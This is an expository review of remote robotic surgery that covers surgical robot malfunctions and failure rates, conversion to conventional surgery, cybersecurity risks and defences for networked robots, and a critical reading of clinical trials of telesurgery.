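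The effect on the patient depends on the difference in skill between the remote and local surgeons. A slightly less experienced local surgeon might finish the same operation more slowly. One who cannot remove a tumour and repair the kidney might have to take out the whole kidney. One who cannot do that either might have to stop the bleeding, close the wound and send the patient elsewhere for a second operation. A hospital could reasonably accept a local surgeon who can make the patient safe but cannot complete the procedure, as long as the patient knows this before agreeing to telesurgery.

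Wakasa and colleagues provide a little evidence on how much remote help matters. Fourteen trainees removed artificial gallbladders alone and then with a remote specialist, who could take over the controls for difficult steps. They made an average of 0.92 errors alone and 0.42 with help. The difference was not statistically significant, and practice may explain some of it because the trainees always worked alone first.

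Over time, telesurgery could also erode the skills of the local surgeons who serve as its back-up. Sun and colleagues point out that if remote experts always do the critical steps, local surgeons get less practice at operating and at dealing with complications. They recommend giving local surgeons a growing share of real operations, after training on simulators and with two consoles. The remote surgeon can use a console to take over a difficult step, then let the local surgeon do the next one. That way, the local surgeon will have operated on living patients with the same robot before having to take over in an outage.

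## Equipment failure and cyberattack

A surgical robot can break down even when the network is working. In telesurgery, a broken arm or instrument can be harder to deal with than a lost connection, because the back-up console beside the patient controls the same arms and instruments.

### Faults by part

Instruments break more often than any other part. Thin wires move their tips, and hospitals reuse each instrument on many patients. *Intraoperative robotic surgical system-related problems in robot-assisted thoracoscopic surgery* (Ogihara, Omata and colleagues, 2024) reports equipment problems in 15 of 544 da Vinci chest operations at a Tokyo hospital. Six were ordinary instrument failures, such as a snapped wire or jaws that no longer gripped properly, and the team switched to another instrument each time. In five more, a robotic stapler failed to cut through an airway or an artery to the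 lung, and a doctor at the table finished the cut with a hand-held stapler.

The other four problems affected the whole robot. Someone unplugged the power cable during one operation. In another, the robot stopped itself after detecting an abnormal current from an electric scalpel used by the doctor at the table. Twice the instruments moved unevenly, and a restart fixed the problem, but no one found the cause.

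*Error reporting from the da Vinci surgical system in robotic surgery* covers 1,228 operations at a Canadian hospital between 2012 and 2015. The robot's log recorded faults in 61 of them. Pressure sensors in the arms accounted for 25 of these cases and electronic communication for 13. Fewer involved the encoders (sensors that measure joint angles), the light source, the switches or the batteries, and one involved a software or hardware error. Only one operation was delayed.

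| Part | Typical fault | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Snapped wire, damaged tip, stapler that stops | Replace it, or finish the step by hand |
| Arm | Sensor reading out of range, arm not recognised | Clear the alert, restart, or use the other arms |
| Camera and light | Lost or blurred picture | Restart or replace the part; convert if that fails |
| Electronics and software | Parts stop communicating, uneven movement | Restart; convert if that fails |
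| Power | Unplugged cable, failing battery | Restore the power and restart |

A light on the da Vinci's patient-side robot shows how serious a fault is. According to Ogihara and colleagues, yellow means the team can deal with the fault while the power stays on, and red means the robot must shut down. The wording of an error message is a less reliable guide. The Canadian log lists all 13 communication faults as "unrecoverable", yet none of those operations had to be converted to another method.

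### Which faults stop an operation and which injure the patient

The FDA collects reports of suspected problems with medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues used language-processing software to sort 10,624 MAUDE reports about surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. The percentages below are shares of the reports in each row, not of operations.

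| Type of fault | Reports | Team restarted the robot | Team converted | Filed as an injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System error | 536 | 43% | 62% | 4% |
| Lost or poor picture | 275 | 19% | 53% | 7% |
| Broken or burnt piece falling into the patient | 1,557 | 0.2% | 2% | 8% |
| Sparking or a damaged tip cover | 1,111 | 0.2% | 2% | 17% |
| Instrument moving or failing unexpectedly | 1,078 | 3% | 9% | 5% |

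System errors and video problems made up only 7% of all reports but 59% of the conversions. Sparking rarely stopped an operation but led to the most injuries, mainly burns. This difference is probably because a system error is by definition a fault the robot has detected, so the robot has already entered its fail-safe state. A spark through a torn tip cover burns tissue before anyone can react, and the robot may not detect it.

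Broken pieces can also go unnoticed. A March 2026 review, *When seconds matter*, describes fragments that surgical teams found only on a scan after the operation. It recommends inspecting an instrument's jaws every time the instrument comes out, which only someone at the operating table can do.

### A shutdown during a hysterectomy

In August 2026, a Japanese hospital published an account of a fault that its team could not clear. *Robot-Assisted Surgery Requiring an Intraoperative Transition to Laparoscopic Surgery* (Kizaki, Samejima and colleagues, 2026) describes a 54-year-old woman having her womb removed with a da Vinci X. Early in the operation, the surgeon felt that two of the arms were handling oddly. After the team removed and replaced the instruments several times, the handling seemed normal.

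The surgeon had removed the womb, closed the top of the vagina and begun checking for bleeding when the robot shut down and the console stopped responding. The team called Intuitive and tried repeatedly to restore the system, then finished the operation by conventional keyhole surgery. The changeover took 26 minutes, during which the patient's vital signs did not change. She recovered without complications.

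An inspection later traced the fault to a communication error inside the console. A second console connected to the same arms, like the backups in the Chinese telesurgery trials, might therefore have allowed the operation to continue robotically.

The hospital then reviewed its 678 robotic operations up to December 2022 and found malfunctions in 53 (7.8%). Of these, 47 were instrument faults, three were system errors and three were other problems. Staff discovered 29 of the instrument faults only after the operation; these were frayed cables that had not affected the surgery. The team cleared the other two system errors and continued with the robot.

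One unrecoverable shutdown in 678 operations is a rate of 0.15%, but with only one case, the true rate could be between about 0.004% and 0.8%.

### How often robots fail

Published failure rates differ by a factor of ten, largely because hospitals count different things. *Critical appraisal of technical problems with robotic urological surgery* reported the highest rate, with machine or instrument failures in 10.9% of 340 operations between 2006 and 2009. Larger and more recent data give lower rates. *AUA 2025* (Pham, 2025) summarises a conference talk on Intuitive's own records of every da Vinci X and Xi operation in 2022. *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system* (Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani, 2025) pooled 25 studies.

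| Source | Operations | What counted as a fault | Operations with a fault | Conversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kizaki and colleagues | 678 | Any malfunction, including wear found afterwards | 7.8% | 0.15% |
| *Error reporting from the da Vinci surgical system in robotic surgery* | 1,228 | Errors in the robot's log | 5.0% | None |
| Ogihara and colleagues | 544 | Problems during surgery | 2.8% | None |
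| Pham | 1,835,192 | Alerts generated by the robot | 2.45% | 0.05% |
| Paciotti and colleagues | 3,308,134 | Malfunctions, as each study defined them | 1.0% | 0.09% |

The Japanese hospital's rate was 2.7%, almost the same as in Tokyo, if only the 15 instrument faults and three system errors that appeared during surgery are counted. Its overall rate was 7.8%, nearly three times Tokyo's.

The conversion rate is a better measure for comparing robots, because teams are more likely to record a change of surgical method than a frayed cable. In the two largest datasets, the rate was between one in 1,100 and one in 2,000 operations. At the lower rate, the 3.1 million da Vinci procedures of 2025 would have included about 1,550 conversions. The risk to each patient is small, but a busy hospital is likely to have a conversion eventually.

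Newer robots have much shorter records. *Robot-Assisted Radical Prostatectomy Performed with the Novel Surgical Robotic Platform Hugo™ RAS* reports 17 error alerts in 132 prostate operations, eight of them in the first nine operations. One alert required a full restart, and that operation took more than six hours. *The Hugo™ RAS system in gynecologic robotic surgery* lists two conversions due to console faults among roughly 440 patients. That is several times the da Vinci rate, but two cases are too few for a firm comparison. *Utility guideline and considerations for the novel Hugo™ RAS (robotic-assisted surgery) system* describes two occasions when the robot did not recognise one of its arms at start-up. The team restarted the robot the first time and operated with the remaining three arms the second. *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* reports malfunctions in 10 of 295 operations with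 the Senhance.

### Why a count of reports is not a failure rate

*Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025) is the newest large analysis of MAUDE. It covers 66,651 reports about the da Vinci from January 2015 to June 2025, a period with an estimated 15.9 million operations. That is 420 reports per 100,000 operations, including 55 of injuries, 3.1 of deaths, 21.8 of conversions and 2.1 of abandoned procedures.

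These figures can't be read as failure rates because the database misses many events. About 2% of the reports in the 2016 analysis were voluntary ones from people such as doctors and patients. The rest came from manufacturers and distributors, which must report by law but can report only the faults they hear about. Alemzadeh and colleagues, who treat figures from the database as lower bounds, found 0.46 malfunction reports per 100 operations, while hospitals that published their own records averaged three.

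Intuitive's records for 2022 suggest that the gap persists, with about 50 conversions and 70 abandoned procedures per 100,000 operations. If both sources count the same kinds of event, MAUDE contains fewer than half of the conversions and about 3% of the abandoned procedures. However, the definitions may differ, especially if the company counts operations called off before the first incision as abandoned.

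Reporting habits also change. Reports averaged about 550 per 100,000 operations in 2004–2011 and rose to about 1,000 in 2013. Intuitive had changed how it reported broken instrument cables in 2012, and the FDA and the press raised concerns about robotic surgery in early 2013. Injuries and deaths per operation stayed roughly level, so the robots had probably not become twice as dangerous. The FDA warns against using the number of reports to judge whether events are becoming more common.

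A death may be reported even if the robot did not cause it. Alemzadeh and colleagues read 86 death reports by hand. Half of the deaths were attributed to the inherent risks of surgery, 12% to the patient's history and 7% to a mistake by the surgeon or staff, while nearly a third of the reports contained no usable information. Malfunctions played a larger part in injuries, appearing in 62% of the 410 injury reports they read.

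Comparisons between models need the same caution. Hsieh and Huang found that the single-incision da Vinci SP had 30 times as many injury reports per operation as the X and Xi. A gap that large deserves investigation, but the SP is newer, and surgeons use it for a different mix of operations and may report its problems more diligently.

Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, found 546 events in MAUDE for hip-replacement robots, of which 56% were hardware failures during surgery. These figures show which kind of problem people report most, but a hospital cannot use them to work out how often a hip robot will fail, because there is no count of operations to divide by. Calculating that rate would require a registry of every operation, including the uneventful ones, as Hsieh and Huang recommend.

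### Converting to keyhole or open surgery

When a robot fails permanently, the team must remove its instruments from the patient and then move the robot away before continuing the operation, as the Japanese case shows.

The team first has to stop trying to repair the robot. Much of the 26 minutes probably went on calling Intuitive and trying to restore the system, which was reasonable with a stable patient but would not be with a bleeding one. Someone losing 100 millilitres a minute would lose 2.6 litres in that time, about half of an adult's blood. *When seconds matter* recommends agreeing beforehand on how to troubleshoot and when to give up.

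Waiting too long to convert can harm the patient even without heavy bleeding. Alemzadeh and colleagues describe a chest operation in which an electronic part failed and the robot could not recover. The surgeon worked the camera by hand instead of converting. The operation became very long, the carbon dioxide that holds the chest open leaked out, and the patient was injured.

If the patient is bleeding, someone at the table has to control it before dealing with the robot. The assistant can clear the view with suction and press on the vessel with an instrument passed through a spare port (a short tube through the skin). When a surgeon converts because of bleeding and the robot still works, a robotic instrument can sometimes hold the vessel while the team prepares. After a shutdown, an instrument already gripping the vessel may keep holding it, but the surgeon can no longer reposition the instrument.

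The next step is to free any tissue in the instruments' jaws. In the Japanese case, one instrument was still holding a ligament beside the womb. The team pressed the emergency stop and used a release kit, a tool for opening the jaws by hand. They pulled all the instruments out only after checking that none was holding tissue. If an instrument is clamping an artery, someone has to put another clamp on the artery before opening the instrument's jaws.

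The team then detaches the arms from the ports and rolls the robot away from the table. The robot is heavy, and AORN's *When the Robot Malfunctions*, a guide for operating-theatre nurses, describes staff hurting themselves while moving one. It recommends having people on hand who know how to move the robot, keeping the path around the patient clear, and having the key for releasing a locked arm within reach.

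For keyhole surgery, the surgeon can often use the existing incisions. The Japanese team put an ordinary keyhole camera through the port at the navel and worked through two others. The positions felt unfamiliar, but it helped that the assistant's port was where the hospital normally puts one for keyhole surgery. The team also repaired a three-centimetre tear in the outer layer of the rectum. Open surgery requires a larger incision but is usually the quicker way to reach heavy bleeding. AORN advises opening and counting the basic instruments for open surgery before every robotic operation.

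Conversion therefore depends on skills that the robot makes less necessary. Kizaki and colleagues note that beginners in keyhole surgery can safely perform robotic operations, but conclude from their case that robotic surgeons need keyhole training too. Their department now rehearses conversion in simulations.

| Step | In an ordinary robotic operation | If the lead surgeon is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
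| Deciding to convert | Lead surgeon, with the team | Lead surgeon can advise if the link and picture work |
| Controlling bleeding | Assistant, then lead surgeon at the table | Local team only |
| Freeing tissue and removing instruments | Assistant and lead surgeon | Local team only |
| Detaching and moving the robot | Nurses and assistant | Local team only |
| Completing the operation | Lead surgeon | Local surgeon |

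In telesurgery, the local team has one fewer expert in the room. Once the team removes the robot's instruments and camera, the remote surgeon may not be able to give useful advice. For advice to continue, the hospital has to connect the ordinary keyhole camera to the network or, in open surgery, put another camera above the wound.

Even minor faults require someone at the operating table. In Tokyo, a doctor beside the patient had to complete five stapler cuts, two of them through arteries to the lung. In telesurgery, a local surgeon must be able to do the same at any moment, even if the robot and network are otherwise working.

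### What an attacker could disrupt

A networked robot could fail because of deliberate interference as well as accidental equipment faults. *To Make a Robot Secure* (Bonaci, Herron and colleagues, 2015) tested such interference on Raven II, a research robot, with 20 engineering students who moved rubber blocks on a pegboard.

The researchers could delay or discard the operator's commands, change them, or make the robot ignore the operator and follow other commands instead. In one test, three students took between four and twelve minutes to complete a task with irregular delays of 300 to 700 milliseconds, compared with about a minute or less normally. They also found that an attacker could misuse the emergency stop to keep halting the robot.

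A cyberattack could also give the surgeon false feedback, such as an altered picture. Surgeons would probably notice if the instruments moved strangely, but an altered picture could lead a surgeon to make a harmful movement that looked correct on the screen.

Raven II was an open research platform, and its designers had paid little attention to security at the time. The experiment shows what can happen to an unprotected robot, but it does not show that anyone could take over a hospital robot today.

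An attack that only blocks data resembles an ordinary communication loss. False commands are more dangerous because they arrive on time, so the timer that detects a lost connection never runs out. Stopping the robot at every suspicious sign is only a partial defense, because an attacker could then halt the operation by causing false alarms.

### Defences and their cost in latency

Encryption scrambles the video and commands so that outsiders cannot read them. Authentication lets the console and the robot confirm each other's identity and reject data that someone has altered on the way. In their industry guidelines, Wang, Buehler and colleagues call for both, and for isolating each hospital's equipment from untrusted connections.

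A private line keeps most outsiders away from the data. In the Japanese *Clinical practice guidelines for telesurgery 2022*, the preferred network is physically or logically separate from the internet. A company may still connect to the robot from outside for maintenance, so the guidelines also require the company to have a plan for controlling that access, and the hospital must approve the plan. *A Review of Robotic Surgery* lists software updates and the hospital's computer systems as further weak points.

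None of these measures helps if an attacker controls the real console, because the robot would accept its commands as genuine. The robot can still reject commands for implausibly fast movements. If it receives 1,000 commands a second and no surgeon needs to move an instrument faster than 200 millimetres a second, it can refuse any command to move more than 0.2 millimetres. This would prevent a sudden jump, but not a slower movement in the wrong direction. At the average speed of 22 millimetres a second that Yuan and colleagues measured, an instrument would reach an artery four millimetres away in less than a fifth of a second.

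Security measures add very little delay. In *Impact of data compression and security devices on telesurgery systems* (Morohashi, Hakamada and colleagues, 2025), five surgeons used hinotori, a Japanese robot, to operate on artificial organs 30 kilometres away. Devices that inspected the traffic added at most two milliseconds, equal to about 1% of the total delay in the Beijing–Sanya pig operations. Encryption added no measurable delay and used about five megabits a second of extra bandwidth.

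It is less clear how much protection the devices gave. They detected a simulated attack in which a computer acted as if infected with malware and probed the network, and they let the robot's essential data through. However, they failed to recognise some of the robot's own traffic, possibly because manufacturers keep the format secret, and a device cannot tell whether a command is false if it cannot interpret it. Morohashi and colleagues conclude that each type of robot will probably need security designed for it.

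The consensus statement *Clinical Recommendations for Remote Robotic Assisted Surgery* calls for each of the two hospitals to tell the other immediately about any security breach. Otherwise, a remote surgeon might keep trusting video that the local hospital has reason to doubt.

### Attacks so far

No attack on a surgical robot during an operation on a patient appears to be publicly documented. This is only weak evidence that the risk is low, because few operations have used long-distance networks and a team might mistake a subtle attack for a fault. Hospitals already have unexplained faults that disappear after a restart, like the two in Tokyo.

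In March 2026, Intuitive, which makes the da Vinci surgical robot, disclosed that someone had got into its business systems through a deceptive (phishing) message and accessed customer and employee data (Intuitive, 2026). The company said that the da Vinci runs on a separate network and was unaffected.

The same month, an attack on Stryker, which makes the Mako bone-cutting robot, disrupted its ordering, manufacturing and shipping. According to Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026), the Mako "is not a connected device" and remained safe to use. It can still receive surgical plans on flash drives, but the company encrypts these and the system checks that the plan is the expected one. Such early assurances can change, as when Stryker first said that it had no sign of malware, then reported later that month that the attacker had used a malicious file to hide its activity.

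The cyberattack on Stryker still affected patients. Stryker said hospitals had rescheduled some operations because shipments of implants made for individual patients were delayed. *Stryker cyberattack delayed some orthopedic cases*, from Becker's, mentions a man in Boston whom staff had already prepared for hip surgery when a company representative could not deliver a bone-graft kit.

An attack on a hospital can be even more disruptive. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026) reports that an incident in October 2026 forced the University of New Mexico's health system to send ambulances elsewhere and cancel appointments at more than 30 clinics. Telesurgery depends on the computer systems of two hospitals, so a similar incident at either one could stop an operation even if no one tampered with the robot.

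## What trials of remote surgery on patients have shown

Networks, robots and hospital computer systems can all fail during telesurgery. Measuring how often they fail, and how often patients are harmed, requires results from many real operations, but for two decades there were hardly any.

### Seventy-two patients in twenty years

Barba, Stramiello and colleagues (2022), in *Remote telesurgery in humans*, looked for every published operation in which the lead surgeon was more than a kilometre from the patient. Only eight of the 2,339 papers they screened qualified. These papers, published between 2001 and 2020, described 73 operations, one of them on a dead body.

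Of the 72 living patients, 44 had keyhole surgery with ZEUS, the robot used for the transatlantic gallbladder operation of 2001. Mehran Anvari's service in Canada treated 43 of these. Barba and colleagues add the 22 patients in Anvari's second paper to the 21 in his first, but many may have been counted twice, because both groups had the same kinds of operation over the same connection.

In the other 28 operations, robots placed needles, wires or screws. In the earliest, an ordinary telephone line connected a doctor in Baltimore to a patient in Rome, and the robot got a needle into the patient's kidney in under 20 minutes. Later teams did ten brain operations, five heart-artery procedures and 12 spinal operations. Delay is probably less of a problem in this kind of work than in cutting and sewing soft tissue, because the surgeon can aim, stop and check before going further.

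These early papers contain little information about safety. Six of the eight gave latency as a single figure, and none described how much it varied during an operation. None included a test of a safety measure on patients.

The number of remote operations then grew quickly, mostly in China. Ferreira, Sugai and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility and Initial Outcomes of Telesurgery in Urology*, found 54 remote operations on kidneys, prostates and neighbouring organs published by June 2024, 53 of them in China. None had to be converted to open surgery. But all 54 came from case reports and small series, which surgeons are more likely to publish when the operations go well.

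Many remote operations may go unpublished. Rocco, Moschovas and colleagues, in *Insights from telesurgery expert conference on recent clinical experience*, report that MicroPort, which makes the Toumai robot, had accumulated more than 100 remote operations on people. Ferreira and colleagues found only two with that robot. Some of the others may have been in other specialties or published later, but very little of the company's experience had appeared in urology journals by mid-2024.

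### Eighteen patients and no comparison group

Tai and colleagues planned their trial in advance and registered it publicly, which makes selective reporting harder. Surgeons at four Chinese hospitals removed part of a kidney from seven patients and the prostate from 11. Ten of the 18 operations connected Hefei and Hangzhou, the shortest route at 450 kilometres, and only two used the longest route, at 2,200 kilometres.

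The remote surgeons completed all 18 operations. Four patients had minor complications, mainly fever, infection and pain. No patient had cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue. Such cells would suggest that some of the tumour was still in the body. Ten months later, no kidney tumour had come back, and all 11 prostate patients had low levels of PSA, a protein that rises if prostate cancer returns.

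These are good results for experienced surgeons and carefully chosen patients, but without a comparison group they can't show whether distance made any difference. The trial also had fewer patients than its stated assumptions require. Tai and colleagues say they based the sample size on an expected success rate of 90% and a margin of error of five percentage points, for which the usual formula gives 138 patients.

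### The first randomised trial

In a trial published in the *BMJ* in January 2026, Wang, Xia and colleagues randomly assigned 72 patients at five Chinese hospitals to telesurgery or to robotic surgery with the surgeon in the same hospital. Patients needed either their prostate or part of a kidney removed. The remote surgeons were 1,000 to 2,800 kilometres away, and every surgeon had done more than 500 robotic operations.

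An operation counted as a success if it met four conditions:

- it followed the planned steps
- it caused no obvious injury to a large blood vessel or neighbouring organ
- it needed no change of method, including a handover from the remote surgeon to the local one
- no fault in the system forced the team to postpone it

This was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a chosen margin, in this case ten percentage points. For the new method to pass, the whole range of plausible differences had to lie above −10 percentage points.

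| | Telesurgery | Local surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Patients randomised | 36 | 36 |
| Patients operated on in the trial | 32 | 31 |
| Successes among those operated on | 32 (100%) | 30 (96.8%) |
| Successes with withdrawn patients estimated | 36 of 36 (100%) | 34 of 36 (94.4%) |
| Median operating time | 151.5 minutes | 135 minutes |
| Median blood loss | 50 ml | 50 ml |
| Median hospital stay afterwards | 6 days | 5.5 days |
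| Cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue | 3% | 16% |
| Serious complications | 1 | 0 |

Telesurgery passed the trial's test. Average network delays were under 50 ms, and almost no video frames were lost. The only serious complication was a heart attack in a telesurgery patient, which the team judged not directly related to the operation.

The only observed failure was in the local group. Before the patient was ready for anaesthesia, a piece of equipment crushed one of the robot's cables. The manufacturer delivered a replacement two days later, and the operation went well the day after that.

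The table shows 34 successes out of 36 in the local group, but one of the two failures was a statistical estimate and did not actually happen. Nine patients withdrew after randomisation, four from the telesurgery group and five from the local group, so the researchers had no trial result for them. They used a statistical model to estimate what the results would have been, based on the other patients' results and on details such as the surgeon, hospital and type of operation. The model estimated success for all four telesurgery patients and for four of the five local patients.

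All the cases of cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue were in prostate operations, one in 17 remote operations and five in 16 local ones. The difference looks large, but with so few cases the result is also compatible with no difference, and there is no obvious reason why a surgeon would remove a tumour more completely from another city. Wang, Xia and colleagues call for more research and do not claim a benefit.

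### How much depended on one cable

Wang, Xia and colleagues put telesurgery's success rate two percentage points above local surgery's when they included estimated results. The plausible range ran from three points lower to 15 points higher. It was narrower for the 63 patients who had their operations in the trial, from 0.1 points lower to three points higher.

That result is surprisingly precise for 63 patients and one failure. The researchers used a Bayesian model, which combines the data with assumptions made beforehand, and with only one failure in the data, those assumptions strongly affect the result. Newcombe's method, a standard calculation that needs no such assumptions, gives a range from eight points lower to 16 points higher for the same patients. Telesurgery still passes by this method, but narrowly.

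A crushed cable is unrelated to the surgeon's distance from the patient, so it could as easily have happened in the telesurgery group. If it had, Newcombe's method would put the bottom of the range at 16 points lower, and telesurgery would have failed to meet the margin.

The ten-point margin is generous. The team expected at least 98% of operations in both groups to succeed. If local surgery fails 2% of the time, the margin allows telesurgery a failure rate of up to 12%, six times as high. The team had no earlier trial to go by, and chose the margin after talking to engineers and looking at success rates from early da Vinci studies, which ranged from 79.2% to 96.5%. Many of the failures they had in mind were harmless, such as a switch to the back-up console, but the same definition also includes an injured artery, and few patients would accept a sixfold increase in that risk.

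Several other features limit what the trial can show:

- The researchers excluded 309 of the 381 people they screened (81%). Those they enrolled had a body mass index of 30 or less and no severe heart disease, so the results say little about patients who are harder to operate on.
- The medical teams judged success themselves and knew which kind of surgery they had done. A handover is hard to overlook, but whether an injury is "obvious" is a matter of opinion. The team did keep video of the operations and has published its data and code.
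- Follow-up ended after six weeks, too early to know whether the cancer would return.
- Some of the researchers work for Edge Medical, which makes the robot. One of Tai and colleagues' co-authors does too.

Wang, Xia and colleagues attribute the withdrawals to a lack of confidence in Chinese surgical robots and in telesurgery. Most of the patients who withdrew had a da Vinci operation instead. The patients who remained were therefore willing to accept both a new robot and a surgeon operating remotely.

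### A misprinted workload result

After each operation, the surgeons rated their workload on a standard questionnaire. The median score was 29 for telesurgery and 48 for local surgery, so the remote surgeons apparently found the work easier. The paper gives the adjusted difference as −6.26, with a 95% confidence interval from −31.52 to −6.41. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because the estimate lies outside the interval.

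The table seems to show the standard error, with a minus sign, where the estimate should be. An interval of this kind normally extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate. The midpoint of this one is −19, which is also the difference between the two medians, and each end is almost exactly 2 × 6.26 away from it.

The table seems to contain the same mistake elsewhere. It gives the adjusted difference in operating time as 13.67 minutes, but the midpoint of the interval is about two minutes. The 13.67 is probably a standard error, in which case it is not evidence that telesurgery takes 14 minutes longer.

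The intervals look sound, so the error does not affect the main result, but it does mean that the workload difference was probably about 19 points, which is large. Wang, Xia and colleagues suggest that this difference arose because the surgeons knew which group they were in. Participants in the first trial of its kind may well rate the new method generously.

### What 32 operations without a failure can prove

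None of the 32 remote operations needed a handover or conversion. The true rate could still be well above zero, because a rare event can easily fail to happen in a small number of operations. If each operation has a probability *p* of a handover or conversion, the probability of seeing none in *n* operations is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

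(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 32 operations, this gives 8.9%. If one operation in 11 needed a handover, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance that a trial of this size had none.

| Operations without a handover or conversion | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 18 (Tai and colleagues' trial) | 15% |
| 32 (the randomised trial) | 8.9% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
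| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Surgeons convert ordinary da Vinci operations because of a malfunction about once in every 1,100 to 2,000 cases. Showing that telesurgery needs a handover or conversion in fewer than one operation in 1,000 would take about 3,000 operations with no such event, or about 4,700 with one.

A randomised comparison would have to be even larger. If the rate were one in 1,000 for local surgery and two in 1,000 for telesurgery, a trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No one is likely to run that trial, so the answer will have to come from a registry of remote operations.

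The calculation also depends on future operations resembling those in the trial. A hospital that skips the trial's line inspections and constant monitoring could have a rate above 8.9%.

A handover is usually much less serious than an injury, so patients might reasonably accept more handovers with telesurgery than conversions with ordinary robotic surgery. But deaths and serious injuries caused by a lost connection should be rarer than handovers, so measuring how often they happen would take even more operations.

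### Longer distances and other operations

Surgeons have also operated remotely on other organs and over longer routes. Brucchi, Stanco and colleagues (2026), in *Early clinical experience with the Toumai robotic system in general surgery*, review two larger Chinese series. In one, surgeons removed all or part of the stomach from 27 cancer patients 15 kilometres away. They completed every operation remotely. Five patients had complications, none severe. The total delay was 226 ms, of which the network contributed only 32 ms.

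The other series, which was not randomised, compared 20 patients who had their gallbladders removed by surgeons 70 kilometres away with 20 patients treated locally. Blood loss, time at the console and hospital stay were similar in the two groups. The team converted one remote operation to conventional keyhole surgery because of severe inflammation, which could also have happened in a local operation. In another remote operation, the signal disappeared for three seconds. The robot went into standby, the patient remained stable and the surgeon finished the operation.

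Liao, Zhu and colleagues recruited six patients for remote liver surgery, a riskier procedure because the liver bleeds easily (*Feasibility and safety of remote robotic hepatectomy*, 2025).

*The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* describes five operations on patients in Kuwait by a surgeon in Shanghai, about 7,000 kilometres away. None of the patients had complications. During the first operation, latency rose above 300 ms a few times for a second or two, and the system switched to its back-up network. The local surgeon was to take over if latency stayed above 300 ms for more than five minutes, or at once if the video failed or the patient became unstable.

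In two of the Kuwait operations, the surgeon in Shanghai also taught a trainee at the local console. Passing control between the two consoles took less than five seconds, but both people were expecting the handover and already sitting at their consoles. Few other handover times from operations on living patients have been published.

American surgeons have also begun operating on patients remotely. On 25 October 2026, Vipul Patel, who took part in the Orlando–Shanghai pig operations, removed a 66-year-old man's prostate while operating from a hospital 35 miles (56 kilometres) away. A qualified surgeon was in the room with the patient. According to ABC News' *Doctor performs surgery on patient at hospital 35 miles away using robotics* (2026), this was the first such operation between two hospitals in the United States. It was part of an FDA-authorised study that had already included nearly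 a dozen operations between Orlando and Luanda, Angola.

Orlando and Luanda are more than 11,000 kilometres apart, so light in a glass fibre takes at least 110 ms to make the round trip, before any equipment delay. The ABC News report doesn't include latencies or complication rates for the Angolan patients. A surgeon in London has also operated on a patient in Gibraltar. Single operations like these show that a route can work, but they provide almost no evidence of how often it fails.

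### A loose cable in São Paulo

The clearest technical failure in the recent series happened over one of the shortest distances. *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* (Artifon, Kfouri and colleagues, 2026) reports five operations between two hospitals in São Paulo about five kilometres apart. Near the end of the first, a prostate removal, a cable came loose at the patient's hospital and cut the robot off from the console, though the network was still working. The surgeon beside the patient took over for the last ten minutes or so, and the patient went home the next day.

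During another of the five operations, the power went out briefly at the patient's hospital, but a back-up supply kept the robot running. In a third, the removal of a growth behind the throat, the local surgeon said only that the safety of the arrangement "depends", and was worried because the hospital lacked suitable equipment for head and neck surgery.

Five operations, one of which had a handover, are too few to give a useful rate, since the true figure could be anywhere from 0.5% to 72%. Combining the series improves the estimate a little.

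| Series | Remote operations | Distance | Handovers and conversions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tai and colleagues | 18 | 450–2,200 km | None |
| Wang, Xia and colleagues | 32 | 1,000–2,800 km | None |
| Stomach operations reviewed by Brucchi and colleagues | 27 | 15 km | None |
| Gallbladder operations reviewed by Brucchi and colleagues | 20 | 70 km | One, for inflammation |
| *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* | 5 | 7,000 km | None |
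| Artifon and colleagues | 5 | 5 km | One, for a loose cable |

In total, there was one handover for a technical fault in 107 operations (0.9%), but the true rate could be as high as about 4.4%. The estimate is rough because the robots, networks and operations differed, and series with disappointing results may not have been published.

Counting the same patients twice could also make the record look better than it is. *Implementation and preliminary clinical application of a robotic thoracic telesurgery program* reports two trouble-free chest operations between the same two São Paulo hospitals. These appear to be two of the five operations that Artifon and colleagues reported. If so, adding the two papers together would give one handover in seven operations instead of one in five.

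### Whether telesurgery gives more patients access to a specialist

The main argument for telesurgery is that good surgeons are unevenly distributed. Wang, Xia and colleagues describe Chinese patients who have to travel to big cities, pay for the trip and wait for a hospital bed. Artifon and colleagues make a similar case for Brazil, where about 203 million people are entitled to public health care but some regions have far fewer specialists than others. Artifon's team used the hospitals' existing wired network to show that telesurgery does not always need an expensive private line.

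None of the trials tested this argument directly. Patients in both groups of the randomised trial had an expert surgeon, so the trial measured what is lost when the expert operates from far away, but not the benefit to patients who would otherwise have no expert.

The Kuwait operations are an extreme example. They were a demanding test of the connection, but the patients could have had the same surgeon in the room, because he was their own urologist. He operated from the robot manufacturer's headquarters in Shanghai while another experienced robotic surgeon stood by at the hospital in Kuwait, which had already performed more than 2,000 robotic operations.

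Brucchi and colleagues object that the Chinese results come from expert centres with specially prepared networks, back-up consoles and engineers on hand, so they may not carry over to ordinary hospitals. The São Paulo series partly eases the concern about networks, though over only five kilometres. The concern about staff remains, because Artifon and colleagues accepted patients only if a surgeon at the bedside could finish the operation alone.

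That requirement limits which hospitals can benefit from telesurgery. The arrangement also takes more of surgeons' time, because a three-hour operation occupies both the remote surgeon and the local surgeon for three hours. It saves the specialist a journey, which could matter a lot if the journey takes two days, but it does not relieve a national shortage of surgeons.

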